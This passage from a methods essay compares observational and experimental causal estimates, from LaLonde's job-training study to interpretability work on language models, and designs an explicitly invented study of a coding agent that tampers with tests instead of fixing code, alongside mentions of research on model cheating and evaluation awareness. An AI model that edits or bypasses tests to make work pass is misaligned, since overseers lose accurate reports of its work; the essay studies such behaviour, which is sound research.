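| Panel survey, not working in spring 1976 | −$4,020 | −$3,482 | $484 | −$792 |
| Population survey, under 55 | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |

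The household heads had earned about $19,000 in 1975 and the trainees about $3,000, so a plain comparison makes the programme appear to greatly reduce earnings. Adjusting for everything in the records removed most of the error, but the estimate still had the wrong sign.

Difference-in-differences came closer, but LaLonde thought economists would have had good reason to reject it. The trainees were younger, so their earnings would probably have grown faster anyway. Their earnings had also dipped just before the programme, and some recovery was likely without it. Once he allowed for age, the estimate from the household heads changed from $425 to −$749.

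In the women's results, the usual checks did not reliably identify accurate estimates. One comparison group, welfare recipients who were not working in 1976, had 1975 earnings within $100 of the trainees', and every method gave an effect of about $3,000. An economist without the experiment would have had no reason to doubt this figure, which was about $2,100 too high. A different comparison group failed an obvious check, since its earnings before the programme differed from the trainees' by about $1,500, but one method using it gave $870, which was by luck only $19 from the benchmark.

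The $3,000 estimate may have been wrong because women who apply for a work programme are more ready to return to work than women who don't, a difference the survey didn't record. Women in the control group, who applied and lost the draw, earned $877 in 1975 and $3,819 in 1979. The welfare recipients in the survey went from $937 to only $1,602.

### What narrowed the discrepancies

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, recount how Dehejia and Wahba later got better estimates from some of the same data. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to discard survey respondents who were unlike any trainee. They studied only men with a longer record of past earnings, and their estimates came close to the experimental effect for those men, which was $1,794.

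Imbens and Xu then applied a range of modern methods to these data. Once the groups overlapped, the methods gave similar answers, but this does not prove that the answers are causal. A placebo test estimates the programme's effect on earnings from before it began, where the true effect is zero. On LaLonde's data, these tests generally found an effect, which suggests that an unrecorded difference between the groups remained. Imbens and Xu report in an earlier version, *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (2024), that the estimates often missed the experimental benchmark and that ensuring overlap mattered more than the choice of method. Data on lottery players passed the placebo tests. Those records are more detailed, and chance plays a large part in who wins.

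LaLonde's comparison mixed two problems, because the survey respondents had not chosen training and also differed from the trainees in where they came from and which questionnaires they answered. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, separated these problems by randomly assigning participants to one of two experiments. In one, a second random draw decided whether each participant received training in mathematics or vocabulary. In the other, participants chose between the two subjects. The experiments therefore differed only in whether training was assigned at random or chosen.

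Adjustment worked well here. Shadish and colleagues report that ordinary regression removed 84% to 94% of the bias and propensity-score methods removed about 58% to 96%. The results depended heavily on which variables they had measured. Propensity scores based only on sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, the variables a researcher usually has, performed poorly.

Percentages like these need care. The share of bias removed is

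$$1-\frac{|\hat\tau_{\text{adjusted}}-\tau_{\text{experiment}}|}{|\hat\tau_{\text{raw}}-\tau_{\text{experiment}}|}.$$

For LaLonde's male household heads, full adjustment reduced the error from $16,464 (15,578 + 886) to $2,114 (1,228 + 886), removing 87% of the bias. That reduction is as large as many of those in the self-selected experiment, yet the remaining error was more than twice the $886 effect.

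Designs based on a known assignment rule have a better record, though a short one. Three comparisons of regression discontinuity with an experiment found similar effects near the cutoff. In three other comparisons, designs that carefully matched whole groups, such as schools, on an earlier measure of the outcome also reproduced the experimental results.

### Which expert matters for this token?

The closest equivalent to LaLonde's exercise in language models is *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026), which tested whether recordings of a mixture-of-experts model predict what happens when an expert is removed. Developers who want a smaller model often delete experts that look unimportant in such recordings, for instance because the router seldom selects them.

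They examined four statistics for each expert, averaged over a body of text:

- how often the router selects it
- the typical size of its activations
- how much its activations vary
- the average weight the router gives it when it is selected

The models were OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which use between four and eight of their 60 or 64 routed experts for each token. At five layers of each model, the researchers took 200 token positions and ranked the experts in use at each position by one of the statistics. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose, then did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic is informative, removing the top-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

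This gave 60 tests, and none met the researchers' standard for a reliable effect. They measured effects by Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and every d was below 0.23. They then repeated the procedure using the weight the router gave each expert on the token in question. This control reached d = 0.231 at OLMoE's last layer, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.37 and p = 0.0013. It showed no reliable effect at OLMoE's other layers or in the other two models.

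Engmann and colleagues take the control as evidence that the method could have detected an effect in the other tests, but the control closely resembles a result they rejected. The variability of activations at Qwen's last layer had d = 0.222 and an interval of 0.08 to 0.36, almost the same as the control. Its p-value of 0.002 was below their threshold of 0.0025, but they rejected it because a second test based on ranks gave p = 0.036. The control would also have failed this two-test rule, because its rank test gave p = 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 that applied there.

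The individual results also suggest a weak effect rather than none. In Qwen and DeepSeek, the size and variability of activations had a positive d in all 20 tests, averaging about 0.08, though the tests are not independent because the two statistics are related. With 200 positions and a threshold of 0.0025, a test would detect a true d of 0.1 only about 5% of the time, and one as large as the control's about 60% of the time. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge the wide intervals and claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

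A weak effect would still be of little use for picking experts. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.08 would mean the top-ranked expert mattered more at 53% of positions. Even the control's d of 0.231 would correspond to only 59%.

One reason is that the interventions often had little effect to predict. When the researchers removed seven of the eight experts in use at one of OLMoE's earlier layers, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats. At the last layer it rose by 0.431 nats, mostly because of large increases at a minority of positions. So a developer who deletes experts from the earlier layers will do little harm with almost any ranking, and the lack of harm is not evidence that the ranking is good.

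The result also concerns single tokens, whereas deleting an expert removes it from every token. Suppose expert A is used on 20% of tokens, and removing it from one of them raises that token's loss by 0.01 nats. Expert B is used on 2%, and removing it raises the loss by 0.02 nats. B matters more on any token that uses both, but deleting A raises the average loss by 0.002 nats per token and deleting B by only 0.0004. Frequency of use can therefore be a good guide to which experts to delete, even if it fails the token-level test. Engmann and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't refute deletion in practice, where developers also retrain the model afterwards. They add that models with fewer redundant experts, such as Mixtral 8x7B, might give different results.

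### Readable but unused, used but barely readable

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, and it can miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows both failures in a small vision transformer, trained to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. The model splits each image into patches, with one token per patch, and takes its final answer from an extra token called CLS.

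The researchers trained probes to read the count from single tokens at each layer. They also patched tokens between pairs of images that differed by one or more shapes.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch with a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| A patch with a shape | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, around 90% accuracy | No |
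| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, moving shape A's activation from an image containing shapes A and B into one containing only A changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is surprising because A looked the same in both images, so its activation must have carried something about the rest of the image. With more shapes, patching moved the answer in the right direction but often not all the way. In one image with four shapes, patching up to three of them never restored the full count. The tokens seem to carry a rough signal rather than an exact number, which fits with the probes' poor accuracy.

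The final-layer patches are the opposite case. They encode the count accurately, but the model takes its answer from CLS, which by then no longer takes in anything important from them. The count can also be decoded from CLS in the middle layers, but later layers probably keep writing to CLS, so an early change gets lost.

Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images in one model. Their probes were linear, so a more flexible probe might read the middle-layer patches better. The finding that a model can leave readable information unused is harder to dismiss, although patching one token at a time can miss information that several tokens share.

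### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap among features within one layer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively, with "True" or "False", and used a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by the angle between each feature and the probe's direction, and once by how strongly the model's answer responds to a small change in the feature, estimated from gradients. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

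The researchers removed sets of 16 features at a time, and also the probe's whole direction, and counted how often the answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features with the largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features closest in angle to the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
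| Random features | 0.8% |

Intervening on features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model changed about 6% of answers, but it shifted the probe's score far more than intervening on the shared features did. In that comparison, what the probe reads differs from what the model uses.

The other rows qualify the paper's title. Removing the probe's direction changed more answers than any set of 16 features in the table, so in this case what the probe decoded was also causal. What failed was the use of angles to find the features responsible. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is

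$$f_i\,(w\cdot d_i),$$

where $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $d_i$ its direction and $w$ the probe's direction. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. The ranking by angle puts the first feature ahead. The selection that recovered nearly the whole effect took activity into account, and it used only recordings and the probe, with no gradients from the model's answer. A better observational measure did more here than adding information about the model's sensitivity.

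These results come from one layer of one model. The edits set features to zero, which also removes any constant signal. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues see this consistency as a sign of causal control. It could also mean that the edit pushed the model towards "False" regardless of the statement.

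### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

The studies so far test whether a recording identifies the right component. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether recordings help explain a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for something unexpected, then has another model edit the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

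In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min", and returns a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that the inputs 10 and 2 gave values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test in which a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a description of one edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. True cases were edits that had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false cases were those that had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations. They could not run the edited prompt or edit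 any activations, because that would have been doing the experiment.

The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma for three different predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With written descriptions of activations | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
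| With sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini perform much worse. More requests, more token positions and automated attempts to improve the prompts made no difference. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B.

The predictors did use the descriptions of activations. In one case, a request named nobody, but Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not affect Gemma's output. Without the descriptions, it had correctly predicted that the change would matter, because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

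Most tool outputs included both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour, but very few linked the two. The written descriptions contained an explicit link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, but adding these hints to the transcript raised the predictor's AUROC by only 0.001.

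One defence of such tools is that they suggest explanations for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had done this. When they gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the tool's explanation in at least 60% of attempts for every case.

They also tested whether a model's access to its own activations gives it an advantage in predicting itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

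The test probably favours reading the transcript over using the tools. CHIVE can only verify causes that can be changed by editing the prompt, which are visible in the text, and the behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the company uses these tools for harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something, which may have clearer representations. But they still advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive, because the tools failed on the most similar questions that have checkable answers.

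### What the surviving findings have in common

These cases don't give a survival rate. Researchers chose them for different reasons, sometimes because they expected a mismatch, and "survival" can mean that an effect has the right sign, the right size or only the right rank.

In the social sciences, observational estimates came closest to experimental results when researchers knew why some people were treated and others weren't, either because a rule such as a cutoff decided it or because they had measured what drove the choice. This mattered more than sophisticated statistics. Inside networks, the measures that best predicted the effects of interventions described what was happening on the input in question, such as the router's weight on that token or a feature's activity on those statements. Averages over a whole body of text and angles between directions did worse. This pattern inside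 networks comes from only a handful of results and should be tested on new ones.

There is too little evidence to say whether plain correlations fail more often than designed contrasts. Some plain correlations held up. Readings of emotion directions across activities closely predicted the effects of steering, and reasoning that began with "Okay" was still longer when researchers forced the model to start with that word. Others failed badly. For example, some attention heads were correlated with the nesting rule across models but worked against it.

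Designed contrasts also have a mixed record. Comparisons within one text or run found neurons that contributed to looping and a direction that contributed to cheating in Qwen, but would have missed a direction that affected cheating in GPT-OSS-20B. Directions from matched prompts about evaluation barely predicted when a model believed it was being tested, although steering with one of them had an effect. In these examples, designed contrasts missed real causes more often than they pointed to false ones. The examples may not be typical, because researchers are more likely to follow up a contrast that found something.

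A better contrast also can't fix every failure. LaLonde's estimates were wrong because of confounding, but the final-layer patches in the counting model were not confounded. Two images that differ only in the number of shapes would probably still produce different activations in that layer, but those activations would have no effect on the answer.

No published study seems to have properly repeated LaLonde's exercise on a network, using the measured effects of many components as a benchmark for several observational designs. This would be easier than in economics, because LaLonde had one programme and two national surveys, whereas a researcher with an open model can ablate thousands of components and apply every design to recordings of the same runs.

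## How should an observational study of model internals be designed and reported?

If a model no longer exists, researchers can't run an ablation to correct a wrong conclusion about it, so they need a careful design and ways to detect when that design fails. The study below, whose agent, logs and results are all invented, shows how this could work.

Suppose a company ran a coding agent on 75 software repositories and later deleted the agent's weights. It kept a random sample of the transcripts and the activations from one middle layer at every token. Before the deletion, researchers had built a "repeated failure" feature by taking the average activations on short stories about people who keep failing and subtracting the average on short stories about people succeeding. None of the stories involved programming. The agent sometimes tampered with a repository's tests instead of fixing the code,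 and the researchers want to know whether the feature becomes more active before this happens.

### Two estimands

Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in the reading during run $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the agent later tampers with the tests. The descriptive estimand is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid Y_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid Y_i = 0],$$

calculated within each repository and then averaged over repositories. The causal estimand compares the risk of tampering if someone had set the rise to a high or a low value:

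$$\frac{P(Y_i = 1 \mid do(\Delta_i = \text{high}))}{P(Y_i = 1 \mid do(\Delta_i = \text{low}))}.$$

The researchers can answer the first question directly from the logs, but they can answer the second only if no uncontrolled variable affects both the reading and the tampering. They therefore make $\theta$ their main result and treat the causal ratio as something the logs might support.

### The causal diagram and the contrast

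A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The arrow under study runs from the reading to tampering. Each row of the table adds a common cause, a node with arrows to both the reading and tampering, and the last column describes how the design deals with it.

| Common cause | Why it may raise the reading | Why it may lead to tampering | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failed tests | Error messages fill the transcript | The agent runs out of honest options | Every run enters the study at its third failure |
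| Repository | Its code and messages have their own vocabulary | Its tests may contradict each other | Compare only runs on the same repository |
| A plan to tamper | The agent writes about being stuck | The agent carries out the plan | Exclude runs that have already mentioned changing tests |
| Faulty computing environment | Tests fail for no visible reason | The agent concludes that the tests are broken | None, so the study needs a separate check |

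The researchers use 15 repositories to try out definitions, then write down their plan before opening the other 60. A run enters the study when its third failed test result arrives. They average the reading over the agent's next 200 tokens and subtract the average over its first 200 tokens in the run. They count tampering if the agent edits, deletes or bypasses a test within the following ten turns.

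They exclude runs in which the user asked for changes to the tests, runs that mention such changes before the second window ends, and runs that crash before the ten turns are over. They report the number of exclusions for each reason, separately for high and low readings, because a crash could depend on the agent's state. The people who mark tampering in the transcripts don't see the readings.

Four entry points, three window lengths and two exclusion rules would allow 24 analyses. If these were independent and the feature had no link to tampering, the chance that at least one gave p < 0.05 would be 71%. In practice the analyses would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

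If a high reading makes the agent write worse code, it also causes some of the failures, and this design leaves out that part of the effect because it enters every run at its third failure.

In the 60 repositories, 1,200 runs qualify, and the model later tampers in 216 of them. The reading rises by 0.5 standard deviations more in those 216 runs than in the others, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.75.

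### Counting transcripts instead of tokens

The second window supplies 240,000 tokens, but tokens from the same run resemble each other. If each run contributes $m$ tokens and the readings at any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 200$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this is 10.95, so the 240,000 tokens carry as much information as about 21,900 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make standard errors 3.3 times too small and produce a "significant" effect about 55% of the time when there was none. Using windows with ten times as many tokens per run, with the same correlation, would raise the effective number only to 23,800, and no window length could raise it above 1,200/0.05 = 24,000.

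The remedy is to resample whole transcripts, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did. The researchers draw transcripts at random with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this several thousand times to see how much the result varies. Here they draw whole repositories with all their transcripts, because runs on the same repository also resemble each other.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) resampled whole documents to compare features from different sparse autoencoders. In a simulation with a known answer, the 95% intervals contained that answer 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. Coverage fell well below 95% when a few rare documents strongly affected the estimate. A single repository with dozens of tampering runs could cause the same problem in the log study, so the researchers should also report the result with each repository left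 out in turn.

Resampling documents also doesn't capture every source of uncertainty. In one of Suvorikova and colleagues' comparisons, retraining the autoencoders with different seeds contributed a standard error of 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from sampling documents. Likewise, the interval in the log study applies only to this agent and this version of the feature, and a feature built from different stories might give a different result.

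An analysis that ignores dependence between units can produce significant results too often. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023) give an example in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*. Achen and Bartels found that after the shark attacks of 1916, support for Woodrow Wilson fell more in New Jersey's beach counties than in its other counties (p = 0.01), but their calculation treated counties as independent. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of a coastal state and an election year without shark attacks. The result was significant in 27% of them, instead of the expected 5%, and the estimate was larger than the original in 32%.

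The researchers can run a similar test in the log study by picking half of the calendar days at random, labeling all runs from those days "tampering", and redoing the analysis. They can repeat this a thousand times, picking new days each time. If far more than 5% of these fake results are significant at the 5% level, runs from the same day probably share something, such as a software update, that the standard errors don't account for.

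### Looking for effects that should not exist

One common cause in the diagram, the faulty computing environment, was left uncontrolled. A negative-control outcome can help to detect it. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for such an outcome, following earlier work by Lipsitch and colleagues. The exposure must not cause the control outcome, and the control outcome must be subject to the same bias that researchers worry about in the main study.

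Suppose the company's platform contacts a package server once per turn, whatever the agent is doing, and logs whether the server responds in time. The agent's activations can't slow the server down, but a faulty environment can cause both timeouts and tampering. If the feature predicts timeouts, the runs with high feature readings probably had worse environments.

Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result. Under the plan, a result counts as null only if the whole 95% interval for the risk ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Runs whose reading rose by more than their repository's median have timeouts 1.1 times as often as the others, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.7. The check is therefore inconclusive, because the interval extends beyond both limits, though many papers would report that the study passed because the interval includes 1.

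Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why this matters. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a sound design fails the check and $p_1$ the chance that a flawed one does. After a pass, the odds that the design is sound are

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.05$, passing a check that would catch 80% of flawed designs raises the probability that a design is sound from 50% to 83%. Passing a check that would catch only 10% raises it to 51%. Researchers who test their own designs have an incentive to prefer weak checks, which Eggers and colleagues discuss as "null-hacking".

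Even a precise null would not rule out confounders that don't affect the server, such as a user who demands a quick result. A failed check can also mislead, because, as *Negative controls* points out, measurement error or selection can produce a spurious association without any confounding. Researchers therefore need to explain which bias a control should detect and why. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias and only 4.3% explained why the control would share it.

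### A time when the effect is impossible

The second check is a placebo test, like the one Imbens and Xu ran on earnings from before LaLonde's programme. Hottes, Skowronski and colleagues (2011), in *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, studied about 140,000 older people in Manitoba. During the flu season, people vaccinated that year and in both previous years had lower odds of dying than people vaccinated in none of the three (odds ratio 0.71). But the ratio was even lower before the season began, at 0.58.

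The vaccine appeared to prevent deaths even when no flu was circulating, which it can't do, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for recorded characteristics, including illnesses and medical visits, made the vaccine look even more effective, and none of the methods Hottes and colleagues tried removed the bias.

In the log study, the equivalent is the period before the first failed test. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* describes a similar comparison of two periods before the exposure. The researchers measure how much the reading changes from the start of each run to just before its first failure. This change should not yet differ between runs in which the model later tampers and the other runs, because no tests have failed. The difference is 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.20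 to 0.24, and anything within 0.25 of zero counts as null under the plan.

This is good evidence that no differences were already affecting the reading early in the run, but a fault in the environment that appears only when the agent runs the tests would go undetected.

### Other directions in the same activations

The reading might also rise because activations in general drift as a transcript gets longer. To test this, the researchers repeat the analysis on 999 random directions whose variance on ordinary transcripts is within 10% of the feature's. They match the variance because an arbitrary direction often varies less than a feature does. If 11 of the 999 directions show at least as large a difference as the feature, the p-value is (1 + 11)/(999 + 1) = 0.012.

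This check needs only the stored activations, unlike a randomised-network null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the controls that need no retraining.

Another meaningful feature is a stricter comparison than a random direction, because most random directions have no clear meaning. Eggers and colleagues give an example from Ukraine. Peisakhin and Rozenas found that precincts with better reception of Russian television news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties. To check whether these precincts were more pro-Russian anyway, they repeated the analysis with reception of Russian sports channels and found no such link.

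The log study could use a feature that responds to error messages of any kind. This feature should not predict tampering when the "repeated failure" reading is held constant. If it does, something about the errors themselves may explain the original result.

### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

These checks cover only the problems the researchers thought of. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

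Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a confounder by two ratios. For a confounder with two categories, $R_A$ is how many times more common the riskier category is among cases with the feature than among those without it. $R_Y$ is how many times higher the risk of the behaviour is in that category than in the other. If the observed risk ratio is $RR$, the true ratio is at least $RR/B$, where the bounding factor is

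$$B = \frac{R_A R_Y}{R_A + R_Y - 1}.$$

To explain away the whole association, a confounder needs $B \ge RR$. If both its ratios equal $x$, this means $x^2/(2x-1) \ge RR$, and the smallest solution above 1 is

$$x = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) named this number the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. In the legal-and-chat example, the risks are 50% and 20%, so the risk ratio is 2.5 and the E-value is about 4.4.

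Genre is the confounder in that example. Its ratios are 4 for the feature (80% legal against 20%) and 6 for hedging (60% against 10%). The bounding factor is 24/9 ≈ 2.67, more than 2.5, so genre is strong enough to explain the whole association.

One of the two ratios, 4, is below the E-value of 4.4. A confounder that is weaker on one side can make up for it on the other. With $R_A = 4$, Ding and VanderWeele's formula requires $R_Y$ to be at least

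$$\frac{4 \times 2.5 - 2.5}{4 - 2.5} = 5.$$

In the log study, 24% of the runs with an above-median rise go on to tamper, compared with 12% of the others. The risk ratio is 2.0, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1 from resampling repositories. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) recommends reporting the E-value for both the estimate and the end of the interval nearest to no effect. Here these are 3.4 and 1.9.

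Suppose urgent instructions from users are three times as common in runs with a large rise, and triple the risk of tampering. The bounding factor is 9/5 = 1.8, so the true ratio could be as low as 2.0/1.8 ≈ 1.1, and the lower limit would fall to 0.7. This confounder could not explain the whole estimate, but it could leave the study without clear evidence of an effect. Since the instructions are in the transcripts, the researchers can check how common they are.

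The formula requires a risk ratio, but statistical software often reports odds ratios. For 50% against 20%, the odds ratio is 4, and using it in the formula would give a misleading E-value of 7.5. When the outcome occurs in at least 15% of cases, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. Here that gives a ratio of 2 and a somewhat cautious E-value of 3.4.

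"Without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title means that the inequality holds for any kind of confounder, or several together. Researchers must still judge whether any real confounder is strong enough to explain away the association. This is hard to judge for neural networks, where a property such as format can almost completely determine a reading, as it did for Devbunova's first probe. The E-value also doesn't account for selection bias or errors in marking the transcripts.

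VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers can misuse E-values. But of 69 comparison papers that did not report E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Reporting an E-value is better than leaving out unmeasured confounding, because it gives readers a number they can dispute.

### Combining designs with different biases

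Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend answering a causal question with several methods whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement between the methods is most convincing when their biases would push the results in opposite directions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose the methods together in advance, and can vary the population or the measurements as well as the analysis.

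The main comparison in the log study probably overstates the feature's effect if faulty environments raise both the reading and tampering. A second design could follow each run from turn to turn and test whether changes in the reading predict tampering in the next turn. Noise in the readings would shrink that estimate towards zero, so noise couldn't explain a clearly positive estimate.

But both designs use the same feature, so if that feature really tracks the length of error messages, the two results can agree and both be wrong. A third analysis should measure failure differently, for instance by having people rate the agent's words for signs of giving up.

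The researchers can also intervene on another model, an open one that can work on the same repositories. They build the feature from the same stories and run three conditions: no edit, the feature reduced by as much as it naturally rises, and an equally large edit along a random direction. If tampering occurs in 18% of unedited runs, detecting a fall to 12% with 80% power takes about 550 runs per condition, or more if runs on the same repository tend to have similar outcomes.

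To apply the result to the retired agent, they must assume that the feature has the same effect in both models in comparable situations $x$:

$$P_{\text{open}}(Y \mid do(\Delta), x) = P_{\text{agent}}(Y \mid do(\Delta), x).$$

Transportability is the theory of when causal effects carry over from one setting to another. Joshi and colleagues propose using it to predict which prompts an edit will work on, but they present this as an open research question. It is a strong assumption that an edit's effects carry over from one model to another, since even patterns observed without an edit can differ. For example, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' "task badness" direction rose before cheating in Qwen but not in GPT-OSS-20B.

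The researchers can test part of the assumption by repeating the log analysis on the open model's unedited runs. If the association in those runs is very different from the one in the old logs, they have little reason to transfer the effect. If it is similar, they can also compare the observational estimate from those runs with the effect of the edit, which helps them judge how far to trust the same design on the old logs.

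### Matching the wording to the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues estimated that roughly half of interpretability claims can be read as stronger than their evidence. They rated each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for what the method could show and once for what the wording implied. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of claims (95% interval about 44% to 63%, allowing for several claims coming from one paper). In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because researchers had trained a probe and written that the model "encodes" something. The rate of overstatement was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain it.

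The interval understates the uncertainty in the percentage. Claude Opus 4.5 made the ratings with some human oversight. When seven language models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 41.9%. Agreement on the wording (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect) was below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

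Their rules also counted "may encode" as "encodes". They placed "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. This inconsistency supports their argument that the field has no settled vocabulary.

The scale below adapts their list of verbs to the log study.

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation in the logs | "is associated with", "predicts" | "drives", "encodes" |
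| The planned comparison, with informative checks passed | "rises before tampering in comparable runs", "consistent with an effect" | "causes", "mediates" |
| Edits to an open model | "changing this direction changes tampering in the open model, at these strengths" | "causes tampering in the retired agent" |
| Edits to the agent itself | "affects tampering on the tested tasks" | "is the mechanism of tampering" |
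| Edits to one particular run, with the sampling noise held fixed | "without this activation, the agent would not have tampered in this run" | "is necessary for tampering" |

From the logs alone, the researchers could write: "After a third failed test, the reading had risen more in runs where the model later tampered than in other runs on the same repository. Our check for faulty computing environments was inconclusive, so they may explain part of the difference."
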